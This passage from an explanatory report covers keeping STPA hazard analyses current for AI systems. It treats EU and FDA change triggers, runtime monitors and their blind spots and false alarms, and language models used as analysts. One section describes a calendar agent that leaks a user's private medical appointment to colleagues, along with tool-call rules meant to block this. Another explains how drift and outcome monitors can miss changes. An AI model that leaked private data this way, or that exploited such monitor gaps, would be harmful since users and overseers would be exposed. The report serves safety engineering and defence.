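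The United States uses a similar idea for medical devices. A manufacturer must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

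Such a plan works like a set of signposts with prepared responses. It can require the manufacturer to retrain the model if accuracy falls below a stated level. But it authorises changes to the device, and conditions in a hospital can change while the device stays the same.

### When only the surroundings change

CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI systems from different companies. One system rates each patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sounds an alarm if they deteriorate. The second system uses the first's rating to set its alarm limits, which are tight for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk patients so that nurses do not face too many alarms.

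The maker of the rating system then updates it with data from more patients, and its ratings become more accurate for elderly people. The maker had planned this update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the group of patients rated low-risk has changed, and nobody has tested the ward system on the new group. Applying the loose limits to patients rated low-risk may have been safe before the update but unsafe after it. The ward system's maker has changed nothing, so that maker has no modification to assess.

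The duty to monitor could fill this gap. *Article 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this should include, where relevant, the system's interaction with other AI systems, devices and software. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to use the results in its continuous risk management. These duties come closest to Leveson's assumption checking because they apply even when the product has not changed.

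Their weakness is that they rely mainly on performance data. The ward system's maker might notice the problem only after the alarm had sounded late for several patients, and only if the hospital passed on the data. Leveson's method would start earlier, by watching the assumption that "low-risk" still means what it meant during testing. The law does not specify which assumptions a provider must watch. The European Union has asked the Commission for guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, and that guidance could specify them.

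The table compares the triggers once the postponed EU rules apply.

| Change | New EU conformity assessment | EU monitoring and risk management | New FDA submission for a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining within an accepted plan | No | Yes | No |
| An unplanned new function that adds risk | Yes, if it affects compliance | Yes | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
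| A new purpose for the same product | Yes, if it alters the assessed purpose | Yes | Yes, if the manufacturer changes the intended use |
| An update to a connected system | Probably not | Yes, where relevant | No, if the device itself stays the same |
| Different patients, fewer staff or more work | No, if the purpose stays the same | Only if the data reveal a problem | No, if the device and its intended use stay the same |

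Even wider use of the same product can be hard to classify. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys software assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it for every job it advertises. The same software now informs the same kind of decision about different applicants. CERRE considers it uncertain whether this is a substantial modification. It suggests that official guidance should list changes to human oversight alongside changes to the model, the wider system and its safeguards. Such guidance would cover a hospital that reorganised its supervision of the ward system, but probably not one whose patients had gradually become older.

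Systems already on the market have a larger exemption. Under the amended Act, if a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting those rules until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline, 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore use an unchanged design for ten years, while its patients changed and its staff halved, and the Act's high-risk rules would never apply to the system. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, would still apply.

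These triggers probably wouldn't cover the coding agent, because writing software is not in itself a listed high-risk use. CERRE notes that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare later versions against. The company that uses the agent would have to set its own triggers. The hospital could set its own by contract. It could require the maker of the rating system to announce each update in advance, and keep the old version in use until somebody had tested the ward alarm with the new ratings.

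## Can monitoring catch unsafe actions that nobody listed?

A weekly check may not find a failed assumption until days after it fails, and a robot or software agent can do harm in the meantime. A runtime monitor works faster because it checks a system's inputs, state or commands while the system operates, and it can report or block a command before it takes effect. The most direct kind enforces the list of UCAs. Other kinds look for unfamiliar inputs or permit only behaviour that engineers have approved in advance, so they might catch dangers missing from the list.

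### Turning an entry into a rule

To turn a UCA into a rule, engineers need a measured signal for each variable in its context, and a condition for blocking or reporting the command. For the park command, a speed sensor supplies the context "the car is moving", and the rule is to block the command whenever the speed is above zero. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2025), in *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis*, write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. If $v$ means that the context holds and $a$ means that the controller sends the command, a UCA of the type "provided" becomes

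$$G(v \rightarrow \neg a)$$

$G$ means "at every step", so the formula forbids the command whenever the context holds. Their software generates these formulas from context tables and builds a controller that satisfies them. They tried it on Lego robots, one of which had to follow another at a safe distance. A monitor could check the same formulas in a system that someone else built.

The other types are harder to enforce. A monitor cannot block a missing command, so it has to send the command itself or raise an alarm. A command that comes one step too early looks harmless until the next step, when the context begins. STPA's wording is also ambiguous, because "not provided" could mean that the command is absent at any moment while the context holds, or absent the whole time. Petzold and von Hanxleden chose the second reading and note that there is no official one.

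A safety rule that checks only the current state can act too late. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a proposed flight test in which a neural network steers one aircraft into formation with another. A separate program checks each of the network's commands and replaces any that would break a safety limit with the closest command that would not. A minimum distance alone would not be enough, because an aircraft at that distance may be closing too fast to avoid a collision. The program therefore has to keep the aircraft out of every state from which no available command could prevent a violation. Engineers work out those states from a model of how the aircraft responds, so the rule can become wrong if that response changes and the model isn't updated.

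Engineers can also turn the causes of unsafe actions into monitoring rules. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* places monitors at several points in a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. One rule requires the braking computer to report that it is braking whenever the car slows sharply, so that the speed controller releases the throttle. When the researchers corrupted this report, the car braked and accelerated at the same time, and its distance from the obstacle fell to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The monitor at the braking computer detected the fault well before that, but the monitors on the network and at the speed controller did not react. In another test, extra messages delayed the sensor data, and the network monitor raised the alarm first.

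The researchers took both faults from loss scenarios they had already written down, and had designed rules to detect those faults. The experiment is good evidence that where a monitor is placed matters, but it does not test whether monitors can catch a danger the analysts overlooked.

### Rules for an agent's tools

Language-model agents act through tools, so a monitor can conveniently intervene when an agent tries to use one. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive rules for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change them and send e-mails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and e-mails the user's colleagues the reason.

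They begin with the people affected, turn what each of them values into possible losses, and look for behaviour that could cause those losses. The user values privacy, so one rule bars the agent from sending anyone details that are private from that person. The colleagues need to know about changes, so another requires an e-mail to every participant after each update. A program outside the agent would check each tool call against four kinds of rule:

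| Rule | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Block | Private details may not go into an e-mail |
| Require | Every participant gets an e-mail after a change |
| Allow without asking | The first notice to each participant |
| Ask the user | An e-mail that may need private information |

Doshi and colleagues tested a mathematical model of this design with Alloy, a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found a leak when the rules were left out but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The result applies to the tools in the model, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

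If the company later gives the agent a chat tool, a rule that names only the e-mail tool would let the agent post the medical appointment in a group chat. Doshi and colleagues propose labeling every tool and every piece of data, so that a rule can block private data from any tool that writes to the outside world, including one added later. This works only if the new tool and the data are labeled correctly, and an appointment with a harmless title like "Dr. Weiss, 12:00" might not be labeled private.

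Other dangers to an agent's users do not fit this kind of rule. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) recommends runtime enforcement mainly where a monitor can observe the event beforehand, the rule is clear, people can tolerate the intervention, and a later review would come too late. A reviewer approving code without reading it carefully fails at least the first two conditions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of runtime guardrails, adds that its strict guarantees are relative to fixed tests of what counts as a violation. The guarantees do not cover whether those tests are right.

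### Why old rules miss new dangers

A monitor built from the original list $L$ has no rule for a command that has since joined the true set $U_t$. In the warehouse with 50 robots, such a monitor could confirm that every robot stopped as soon as a person was 1.2 metres away and report no violations until a collision, and the lack of violations would look like evidence of safety.

Engineers can keep a rule valid for longer by replacing a fixed number with a measurement. A monitor that measures the delay could recalculate each robot's stopping distance and increase the trigger distance as the fleet grows. But if its formula used a fixed braking strength, it would not account for worn brakes.

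Automatic enforcement also makes outdated entries more dangerous. A driver might ignore an old ban and reverse to clear an escape route, but a monitor would keep blocking the command.

### When the inputs look familiar

A detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't need a list of dangers. It compares the system's current inputs with the data used to train or test the system, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Many detectors use the AI model's internal signals. Some measure how far an input's features (the patterns the model extracts) are from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the model is.

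Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither signal shows whether an input is new. A model learns only the features its task requires. They trained one to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features it had learned for telling cats from trucks did not separate cats from dogs, so a common distance measure ranked a dog as less familiar than a known image only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Uncertainty fails in similar cases, because a model can be confident about a kind of input that was not in its training data. It can also be uncertain about an ordinary but ambiguous image, which causes false alarms.

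A better detector of new inputs would still miss some new UCAs. Statisticians distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the right answer for the same inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls the second kind "real drift" and points out that nobody can detect it from the inputs alone if they stay the same. For a control action, the inputs are the sensor readings and the right answer is whether the command is safe. At Moerdijk, the readings at the start of the last restart could have looked the same as in earlier restarts, although the new catalyst had made warming the reactor unsafe. A detector might have flagged the pressure later, once the reaction was under way.

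*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrates this limit using records of 1.37 million loans. The experiment changed which borrowers were recorded as repaying and left their applications unchanged. Four monitors, which tracked the applications and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence, registered exactly zero change in every period. This result was inevitable because none of the monitors received any information about repayment, so making them more sensitive would not help.

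Engineers can measure more of the system, such as the catalyst's composition, so that the change appears among the inputs, which is the same repair as adding a column to the context table. Comparing decisions with outcomes can also help, but in fraud detection, Solozobov notes, the outcome may take 30 to 180 days to arrive, and in a warehouse it may be a near miss or an injury. Even outcomes do not expose every change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs changes in a data stream that one kind of statistical monitor does not react to, even though it receives the correct answers.

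### A supervisor for warehouse robots

Negri's Runtime Safety Supervisor combines several of these ideas. The robot's original design cannot recognise unfamiliar inputs, and radio interference can block a stop command without anyone noticing. The supervisor would sit between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. Its monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and failing sensors. A state predictor simulates the robot a short time ahead to estimate the risk. A decision engine then changes the robot's operating mode, slows it down or stops it.

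Some of the acceptance criteria concern the supervisor's own behaviour:

| Requirement | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Slow down after unfamiliar inputs, drift or sensor degradation | At most 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds, in every test with an injected fault |
| Keep detecting people after one type of sensor fails | At least 99% of such scenarios |
| Deliver safety commands | Resend up to three times without an acknowledgement; all delivered within 50 ms |
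| Intervene without causing new dangers | At least 95% of interventions effective, fewer than 2% creating a new hazard |
| Respond to a decline in performance | Investigate within 24 hours if an indicator worsens by more than 5% |

Reducing speed is a good response to an unlisted danger because it helps whatever the cause. With the braking strength assumed earlier, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second needs about 15 centimetres to stop, even with a 180-millisecond delay. But a robot that takes the full two seconds to slow down could travel almost 4 metres in that time, so the emergency stop must still protect anyone nearby.

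The 5% trigger is less reassuring. Suppose the share of hazards that the robot detects falls steadily from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, as its accuracy does in the scenario with the new lamps. The share would drop below the required 98% after about three days but wouldn't reach the trigger for almost ten weeks. The supervisor would also need an independent way to measure that share, because the robot's own log leaves out anyone it fails to detect. Engineers could use a second type of sensor or have people check a sample of recordings.

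The slides mark all eight safety requirements as addressed by the design. But when Negri presented the slides, the analysis and simulations were still in progress, and neither the pilot nor a later six-month field test with 120 robots had started. No published measurements show how many unlisted dangers the supervisor would catch.

### Confining the system to known scenarios

In *STPD*, Harel (2026) proposes System-Theoretic Process Design, an extension of STPA that reverses its list-based logic. He objects that STPA expects engineers to find most hazardous scenarios at design time, although the number of possible states grows exponentially and AI components change during operation. The objection is weaker against STPA as Leveson describes it, because her assumption checks continue throughout a system's life. It does apply to a monitor that enforces only a finished list.

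Under his method, engineers define a limited number of scenarios in which the system may operate. Each scenario specifies the permitted actions and the required state of every component. All components share a record of the active scenario, and the system blocks any command that does not match that scenario. If the system cannot confidently match the situation to a scenario, it enters a safe mode that allows only conservative actions. When switching scenarios, it also stays in safe mode until every component has confirmed the change.

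Harel illustrates the need with a friendly-fire accident at Kandahar in 2001. Changing the battery reset a GPS unit to navigation mode, so it supplied its own position instead of the target's. Nothing was broken, but the unit was in the wrong mode for the task. A system that required targeting mode throughout a targeting scenario could have blocked the coordinates even if nobody had listed "battery change" as a danger.

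Confinement catches anything outside the approved scenarios but allows everything inside them, which is the opposite weakness from a list of UCAs. "Restart after maintenance" would have been an approved scenario at Moerdijk, with warming by ethylbenzene among its permitted actions. Unless the engineers had included the catalyst's composition in the scenario, the system would have found a match and continued. Harel acknowledges that the method depends on the quality of the scenarios, does not fix software bugs or defective sensors, and still needs formal definition and empirical validation.

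Hobbs and colleagues describe a stricter form of confinement for their flight test. The aircraft fly by day, in good visibility and with no other traffic nearby except a camera plane. If anything else happens, human pilots take control and end the test. The plan assumes that the pilots or ground crew will recognise when this is needed. That is plausible for a short test with a safety pilot on board, but much less so for a fleet of robots working around the clock.

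The three approaches respond differently to each source of change:

| What changes | Rules from the old list | Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Confinement to scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new command, such as reversing | No, unless a general rule covers it | Only if it produces unusual readings | Yes, until someone approves it |
| A new context, such as a driverless moving car | Only if an old rule happens to apply | Often, if the sensors register it | Yes, if the scenarios specify the driver |
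| A warning system that becomes mandatory | No | No | Only if the scenarios specify who decides |
| A new loss, such as workers' privacy | No | No | No |
| New dynamics, such as a longer delay | Only if the rule uses the measured delay | Only if the delay is an input | Only if the scenarios limit the delay |
| New lamps that make a known UCA more frequent | Yes, if another sensor detects the person | Often | Only if the scenarios specify the light |

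A company can combine these approaches, as Negri's supervisor partly does. The combination would still miss a new loss, because no sensor measures changes in what people will accept. It would also miss new dynamics that depend on something nobody measures.

### The cost of false alarms

Engineers could make a monitor more sensitive to compensate for these gaps, but frequent checks turn a small error rate into many alarms. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them flags 1,080 an hour. A 1% error rate is realistic. *LSRE* (2025), which tests a monitor for driverless cars, reports false alarms on 8.29% of frames in half an hour of normal simulated driving, and on 0.98% after a filter removed brief fluctuations.

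Flagged frames often come in runs, so 1,080 of them may cause far fewer interruptions. If each run lasts a second, the robot has 36 false alarms an hour, which is more than one every two minutes. A designer could require three flagged frames in a row. If errors were independent, three false flags in a row would occur about once in nine hours. But a reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting for two extra frames also takes 67 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 centimetres. That is most of the 16-centimetre margin the warehouse robot had in the original fleet of 20.

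*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) measures this exchange for a monitor that checks whether a driving model's planned path matches its stated reasoning. People had judged 25 of 92 cases inconsistent. The rates in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Alarm rule | Inconsistent cases caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 22 | 3 | 16 |
| Two flags in a row | 15 | 10 | 2 |

The stricter rule removed 14 false alarms but missed seven more real problems. Requiring a monitor to catch almost every error can be just as much of a problem, because false alarms can rise sharply. In *TRIM* (2026), the false-alarm rate for a monitor of object detection rose from 24% when it caught half of the errors to 76% when it caught 95%.

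Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that would fail, $d$ the share of those failures that the monitor catches, $B$ the benefit of catching one, and $C$ the cost of a needless intervention. Acting on the alarms pays off as long as the false-alarm rate on successful tasks stays below

$$f^* = \frac{p\,d\,B}{(1-p)\,C}$$

*RESCUE* (2026) uses a more detailed calculation of this kind for robots in simulation. One monitor caught 88% of failures, but often caught them late. Its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, well above the break-even rate of 1.01%, so intervening on its alarms was worse overall than never intervening.

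That comparison counted only lost time and restarts, and including injuries would change it. Suppose one task in 100,000 would injure someone, the monitor catches 90% of these, and the company considers an injury as bad as 10,000 needless stops. The break-even rate is then about 9%. If the company considers an injury as bad as a million stops, the rate exceeds 100%, so it would be better not to run the robot.

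A rate measured before deployment can also become outdated. Engineers can limit false alarms by setting the threshold on data from normal operation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that this does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures, or that it will avoid false alarms when a robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps learning after deployment. In most of its simulations, false alarms occurred on 8% to 9% of successful runs, close to the 10% target. When several conditions changed together, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%. Alarms would therefore be least reliable when the hazard analysis was most likely to be out of date.

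### When stopping is dangerous

All these calculations assume that the intervention is safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop without harming anyone, although it may block an escape route, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues list as a hazard a manoeuvre so violent that it injures the pilot or damages the aircraft. They adapted this hazard from an earlier system that steers aircraft away from the ground, whose designers required that an automatic recovery not cause harm. A program that makes the smallest correction needed reduces this danger, while one that switches to a fixed escape manoeuvre is easier to predict but may interrupt the flight more sharply.

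Leaving safe mode is also a control action, and it can be unsafe. In one of Negri's UCAs, the robot's confidence in its perception recovers and it moves off while a person is still 0.8 metres away. Interventions can also create new hazards. If the limit is that fewer than 2% of them may do so, a fleet that made 1,000 interventions a day could cause up to 19 new hazards a day and still pass.

For the calendar agent, blocking a command can break another rule. If the monitor stops an e-mail because it contains private details, the colleagues do not learn that the meeting has moved. The agent could send a version without the details, or ask the user to confirm the original. But Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation become used to them, and the requests offer no protection if the user always clicks "yes".

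Engineers therefore need to analyse "enter safe mode" like any other command, in each context and for all four types of UCA. Whether the command is safe can also change. For example, pulling onto a motorway's hard shoulder may be the safest response to a fault until the road authority opens the shoulder to traffic at rush hour. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that developers keep numbered versions of the specifications for an AI component's inputs and outputs, and revise them along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. Engineers need to do the same for a safe mode, or the car will keep pulling onto the shoulder after it has become a traffic lane.

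## How is a hazard analysis updated, and what does it cost?

When a road authority opens a hard shoulder to traffic, a car maker has to find and reconsider every judgement that relied on the shoulder being empty, such as the one that justified the car's safe mode, but it does not have to analyse the whole car again. How much work this saves depends on what changed and on how well the first analysts recorded their reasons.

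### A partial update, step by step

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes STPA as a process that engineers repeat after they add or revise a controller. A partial update repeats only the parts that the change could affect. The table shows a partial update for warehouse robots that have just gained the ability to reverse. Its last column shows which parts of the procedure are standard STPA and which are inference.

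| Step | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the change and the assumptions it breaks | "Robots only move forwards" no longer holds | Leveson's assumption checking |
| 2. Mark the affected parts of the control structure | Navigation software, motors, rear sensors, the operator's display | The diagram is standard; marking it is inference |
| 3. Judge the new and affected cells of the context tables | The reverse command in every context, and the old commands while a robot rolls backwards | The judging is standard; deciding which cells to skip is inference |
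| 4. Revise the loss scenarios and constraints | Add a dirty rear sensor as a cause, and lift the ban on reversing | Standard |
| 5. Follow the links to unchanged parts | Look for other constraints that rely on robots never reversing | The links are standard; this use of them is inference |

If a neural network controls the reversing, engineers also have to test the network, as in the cycle of testing and retraining that Senczyszyn and colleagues propose.

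The first step works only if the analysts wrote their assumptions down. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, recommends recording the reason for every verdict in a context table, including "not hazardous". Analysts who work without tables may discard the harmless cases at once. Those cases matter most in an update, because a command can become unsafe only if it was safe before. For example, if the original table contains the note "Stopping in an aisle is safe because all robots travel in the same direction", anyone who searches it for assumptions about direction will find that row, which a list of UCAs would leave out.

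In the second step, an update should follow the arrows in both directions and mark more than the software that gives the new command. Google, in a December 2024 article about its use of STPA, reports that its engineers often understand feedback less well than control. One of its programs reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021 the program received incorrect usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody, and the cut caused a significant outage. The engineers had given a lot of attention to the program's algorithm and much less to the figures it received.

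Software can help with the fifth step. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, store losses, hazards, UCAs and scenarios as linked objects in a Python program instead of in Word or Excel, which many analysts use. Engineers can attach a safety responsibility to a software component and keep the whole analysis under version control. When a component changes, a script could list every entry linked to it, but it would miss any dependency that nobody had recorded, such as a fire plan's assumption that robots stay where they stop.

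### Counting the cells

Suppose the original robot has five commands: drive forward, turn, stop, raise the load and lower the load. The analysts used three yes-or-no variables: whether a person is in the robot's path, whether the robot is carrying a load, and whether it is in an aisle. These give eight contexts. With four types of unsafe control action, the analysts had $5 \times 4 \times 8 = 160$ cells to judge.

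The update adds one command, reverse, and one variable, whether the robot is rolling backwards. There are now $6 \times 4 \times 16 = 384$ cells, of which 224 are new:

| | Not rolling backwards (8 contexts) | Rolling backwards (8 contexts) |
|---|---|---|
| Five old commands | 160 cells, already judged | 160 new cells |
| Reverse | 32 new cells | 32 new cells |

An engineer who checked only the new command would judge 64 of the 224 new cells and miss the other 160 (71%). The missed cells pair old commands with new contexts, and some could be dangerous. For example, if the robot steers with its front wheels, turning while it rolls backwards can swing its front into a shelf.

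The share missed grows with the number of old commands. With $a$ old commands and any number of yes-or-no variables, one new command and one new variable produce new cells of which the fraction

$$\frac{a}{a+2}$$

belongs to old commands. For a machine with 20 commands, that is 91%. The count is an upper limit on the work, because some cells describe impossible situations and some commands have no duration.

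The 160 old verdicts carry over here because the original robot never rolled backwards. They might not carry over if the new column were "the floor is wet". Floors were sometimes wet before the update, and an analyst who had never considered this could have assumed a dry floor in every verdict. The team would then have to check all 384 cells.

Even in the reversing example, the verdict in an old cell can become wrong. Stopping in an aisle was safe for a robot as long as the robot ahead could not back into it. The new column records only whether the robot itself is rolling backwards, so this danger falls among the cells the team has already judged. Counting cells would not reveal it, because a count finds only the cells that have no verdict. The team would find it through the recorded assumption that all robots travel in the same direction.

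### Letting a program fill in the table

Thomas partly automates this work by having analysts write rules instead of judging each row separately. For example, the table for a nuclear plant valve that closes the main steam line has four variables: a ruptured tube, a leak in the feedwater pipe, a leak in the steam line, and whether other systems can provide enough cooling. One rule is that closing the valve without enough other cooling can overheat the reactor. It identifies that hazard in eight of the 16 rows. A program can apply such rules, report where they conflict, and list any rows they don't cover. Thomas used this approach for tables with hundreds of rows.

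A program that generates every combination would also avoid clerical errors. For example, the thesis's printed table for leaving the valve open lists one combination twice and omits another, apparently through a misprint.

If both versions of an analysis are in this form, a program can compare them and list the added rows and changed verdicts. Keeping definitions in a separate table can also limit how much engineers have to redo after a change. Thomas's table for a train's doors has one column for "emergency", and a separate table defines an emergency in terms of fire, smoke and toxic gas. If engineers add another gas sensor, they can revise that definition and have the program regenerate the detailed table, without judging again whether the doors should open in an emergency.

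The same convenience can hide a new danger. A rule written before a column was added doesn't depend on that column, so the program copies the old verdict into both halves of the enlarged table and reports that every row is covered. Merged rows cause a similar problem. Thomas merges eight door contexts into one because keeping the doors shut on a moving train is safe whatever the other three variables are. This could stop being true if passengers in a burning carriage could no longer reach the next one. After adding a column, analysts should therefore reconsider every rule that doesn't mention it, as well as the rows the program leaves blank.

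Engineers can also use the logical formulas that a runtime monitor can check when they update a hazard analysis. If they generate new formulas from the revised context tables, a checking program can test the old model of the controller against them and produce an example of any violation. In *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, software generated such a model for a car's adaptive cruise control, with four states: no action, accelerate, decelerate and stop. The model closely resembled one that other researchers had built by hand. Unlike the handmade model, it did not represent whether the cruise control was switched on, because the analysis had no variable for that.

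Formal methods can't supply a variable or value that nobody has thought of. Thomas gives the example of a door that analysts describe as either open or closed. A program can confirm that the table covers both values, but a person has to notice that the door might be partly open.

### Analysing adaptation in advance

Some systems change their own settings so often that analysts could not update the table each time. Diemert and Weber handle this by treating the part of the system that makes the changes as a set of controllers. One monitors conditions, another analyses the options, a third plans a change and a fourth carries it out. Applying a configuration then becomes a control action, which analysts can judge before the system enters service.

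The risks analysts must consider depend on how the system adapts. If it chooses from options that are safe in all conditions, analysts look for ways it could apply something outside that set. If an option is safe only under certain conditions, they also ask what happens when information about those conditions is late or wrong. If the system invents its own options, they also consider whether it could switch to a fail-safe configuration too late or have outdated goals.

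Besides the underwater vehicle, Diemert and Weber applied the method to the water heater, which had one hazard and 8 UCAs, and to a wireless network of security sensors, which had two hazards and 29 UCAs. They wrote only one or two loss scenarios for each UCA because there were too many possible combinations. The results show that engineers can apply the method, but Diemert and Weber did not test whether it finds more dangers than ordinary STPA.

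The procedure lets analysts reclassify an adaptation during the analysis, and they may also need to do so years later. Suppose a heater's settings are safe at every water temperature in one country, but the company starts selling it in a colder country, where some settings are unsafe at certain water temperatures. The heater's setting now depends on a temperature reading, so the analysts also have to examine late and incorrect readings.

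Diemert and Weber leave hazard analysis of a running system to future work. They review several methods that already combine it with design-stage analysis, but these start from older techniques such as fault trees and HAZOP, not STPA.

### Language models as analysts

STPA is an obvious task for language models because it produces so many entries. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios. In their design, people still define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. A language model then proposes UCAs and scenarios, and an engineer removes the bad ones and adds any that are missing.

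They tested this on an aircraft braking system from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. People familiar with STPA judged the results:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

At most 27 of the 50 scenarios would help update the analysis of an aircraft's brakes. The judges marked another 22 as correct and useful, but these were linked to hazards that the researchers had given the model from other systems in the handbook. One described a satellite that could not send scientific data. The test also did not measure how many real UCAs the model missed, and the handbook may have been in the model's training data.

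The model did better at finding links, which is the task in the last step of a partial update. Given 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five systems, it found every link in the handbook and proposed some that the handbook lacks. A few of these were missing from the handbook by mistake, such as a link between exposing a non-patient to radiation and injuring a non-patient. An engineer still has to check the extra links, because only half of the links proposed for the radiation-therapy system matched the handbook.

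Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o more broadly, on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They considered 20 stakeholder groups and 145 possible losses. The model listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. With human supervision, it merged them into 50, still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas advise. The researchers designed controls for three of the 50.

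The low price covers only generating the hazards. Reading all 1,159 at one minute each would take a person more than 19 hours. Hong and colleagues stress that developers have to judge relevance and severity, and they warn against relying on the model for the whole analysis. But the model did suggest some hazards that they say they would not have anticipated, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. A language model may therefore help find a missing variable, which Thomas's rules cannot do.

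Neither study tested an update. Raeisdanaei and colleagues note that their experiment assumed a static analysis, and they suggest that future tools could search a running system's logs for new unsafe control actions.

### When two lists differ

A company could ask a language model to analyse the system before and after a change and compare the lists. But two analyses of an unchanged system also differ. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, had five language models analyse an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. All five had the same instructions and settings, but their averages ranged from 45 to 183 UCAs per system.

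This happened even though the researchers' software requires a model to fill in the whole table. The software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type, and the model has to describe a UCA or explain why none applies. But the model also draws the control structure, so a model that names fewer controllers or control actions has fewer slots to fill.

Repeating the analysis with the same model usually gave a similar number of unsafe control actions (UCAs), but the number also depended on the wording of the system description. Tetteh and colleagues described their own software in 66, 227 and 490 words, with the same components each time, and got 60, 48 and 80 UCAs respectively. An engineer who only rewrote the documentation during an update could therefore get a much longer list for an unchanged system.

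The comparison can create false differences. The first version of the software matched entries by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controllers. The next version compared the words in each entry. A method that compares meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches, so many entries that looked new were probably old ones in different words.

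Looser matching can pair entries that describe different dangers. The word-based method can accept a match if two entries share at least 40% of their distinctive words. "Robot gives stop command too late, person ahead" and "Robot gives stop command too early, person ahead" share about 75%, so the software could pair them and hide that one danger had replaced its opposite.

Diemert and Weber warn that analysts with different perspectives may draw different control structures, which affect every later step of the analysis. They did not test how closely analysts agree, and say widely different results remain possible.

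An entry that appears only in the second list may describe a new danger, a danger the first analysts missed, an old entry reworded, or a mistake. To find out which, the team can ask whether the entry would have been true of the old system. An entry about turning while rolling backwards would not have been, because the old robots never did that. An entry about a wet floor probably would have been. If so, the first analysis was incomplete, and the company should check whether other systems analysed by the same team have the same gap.

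It also helps to change one thing at a time. The team can edit the old control structure instead of drawing a new one. If a language model does the analysis, the team should use the same version and settings for both systems, and analyze the old system twice to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed. In one test by Tetteh and colleagues, three runs on the same system gave an average of 253 UCAs with a standard deviation of 17, so a rise of 20 after an update would not show that the system had become more dangerous.

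Tetteh and colleagues did not compare the models' analyses with any by safety engineers, so their results show how much the models differ but not which is right. The model with 183 UCAs may have found more real dangers or divided the same ones more finely. At five minutes per UCA, reviewing 183 would take about 15 hours, and reviewing 45 would take under four.

### Hours of work and months of waiting

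Google's first pilot of STPA, which examined the reliability of a service, took two engineers five months of part-time work, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas. In a 2024 article, Google put the time needed to analyse some of its most complex systems at "engineer-weeks of work per analysis". The two figures may be closer than they seem. If part-time meant one day a week, the two engineers spent a total of about 43 working days on the pilot, or just under nine weeks of one engineer's full-time work.

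A smaller analysis can take much less work. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a presentation about a Google programme that selects training material on generative AI, describes an analysis by two facilitators and the programme's owner, who met for about an hour a week. The work took roughly 50 hours in total over four months, and they described the result as accurate but not exhaustive.

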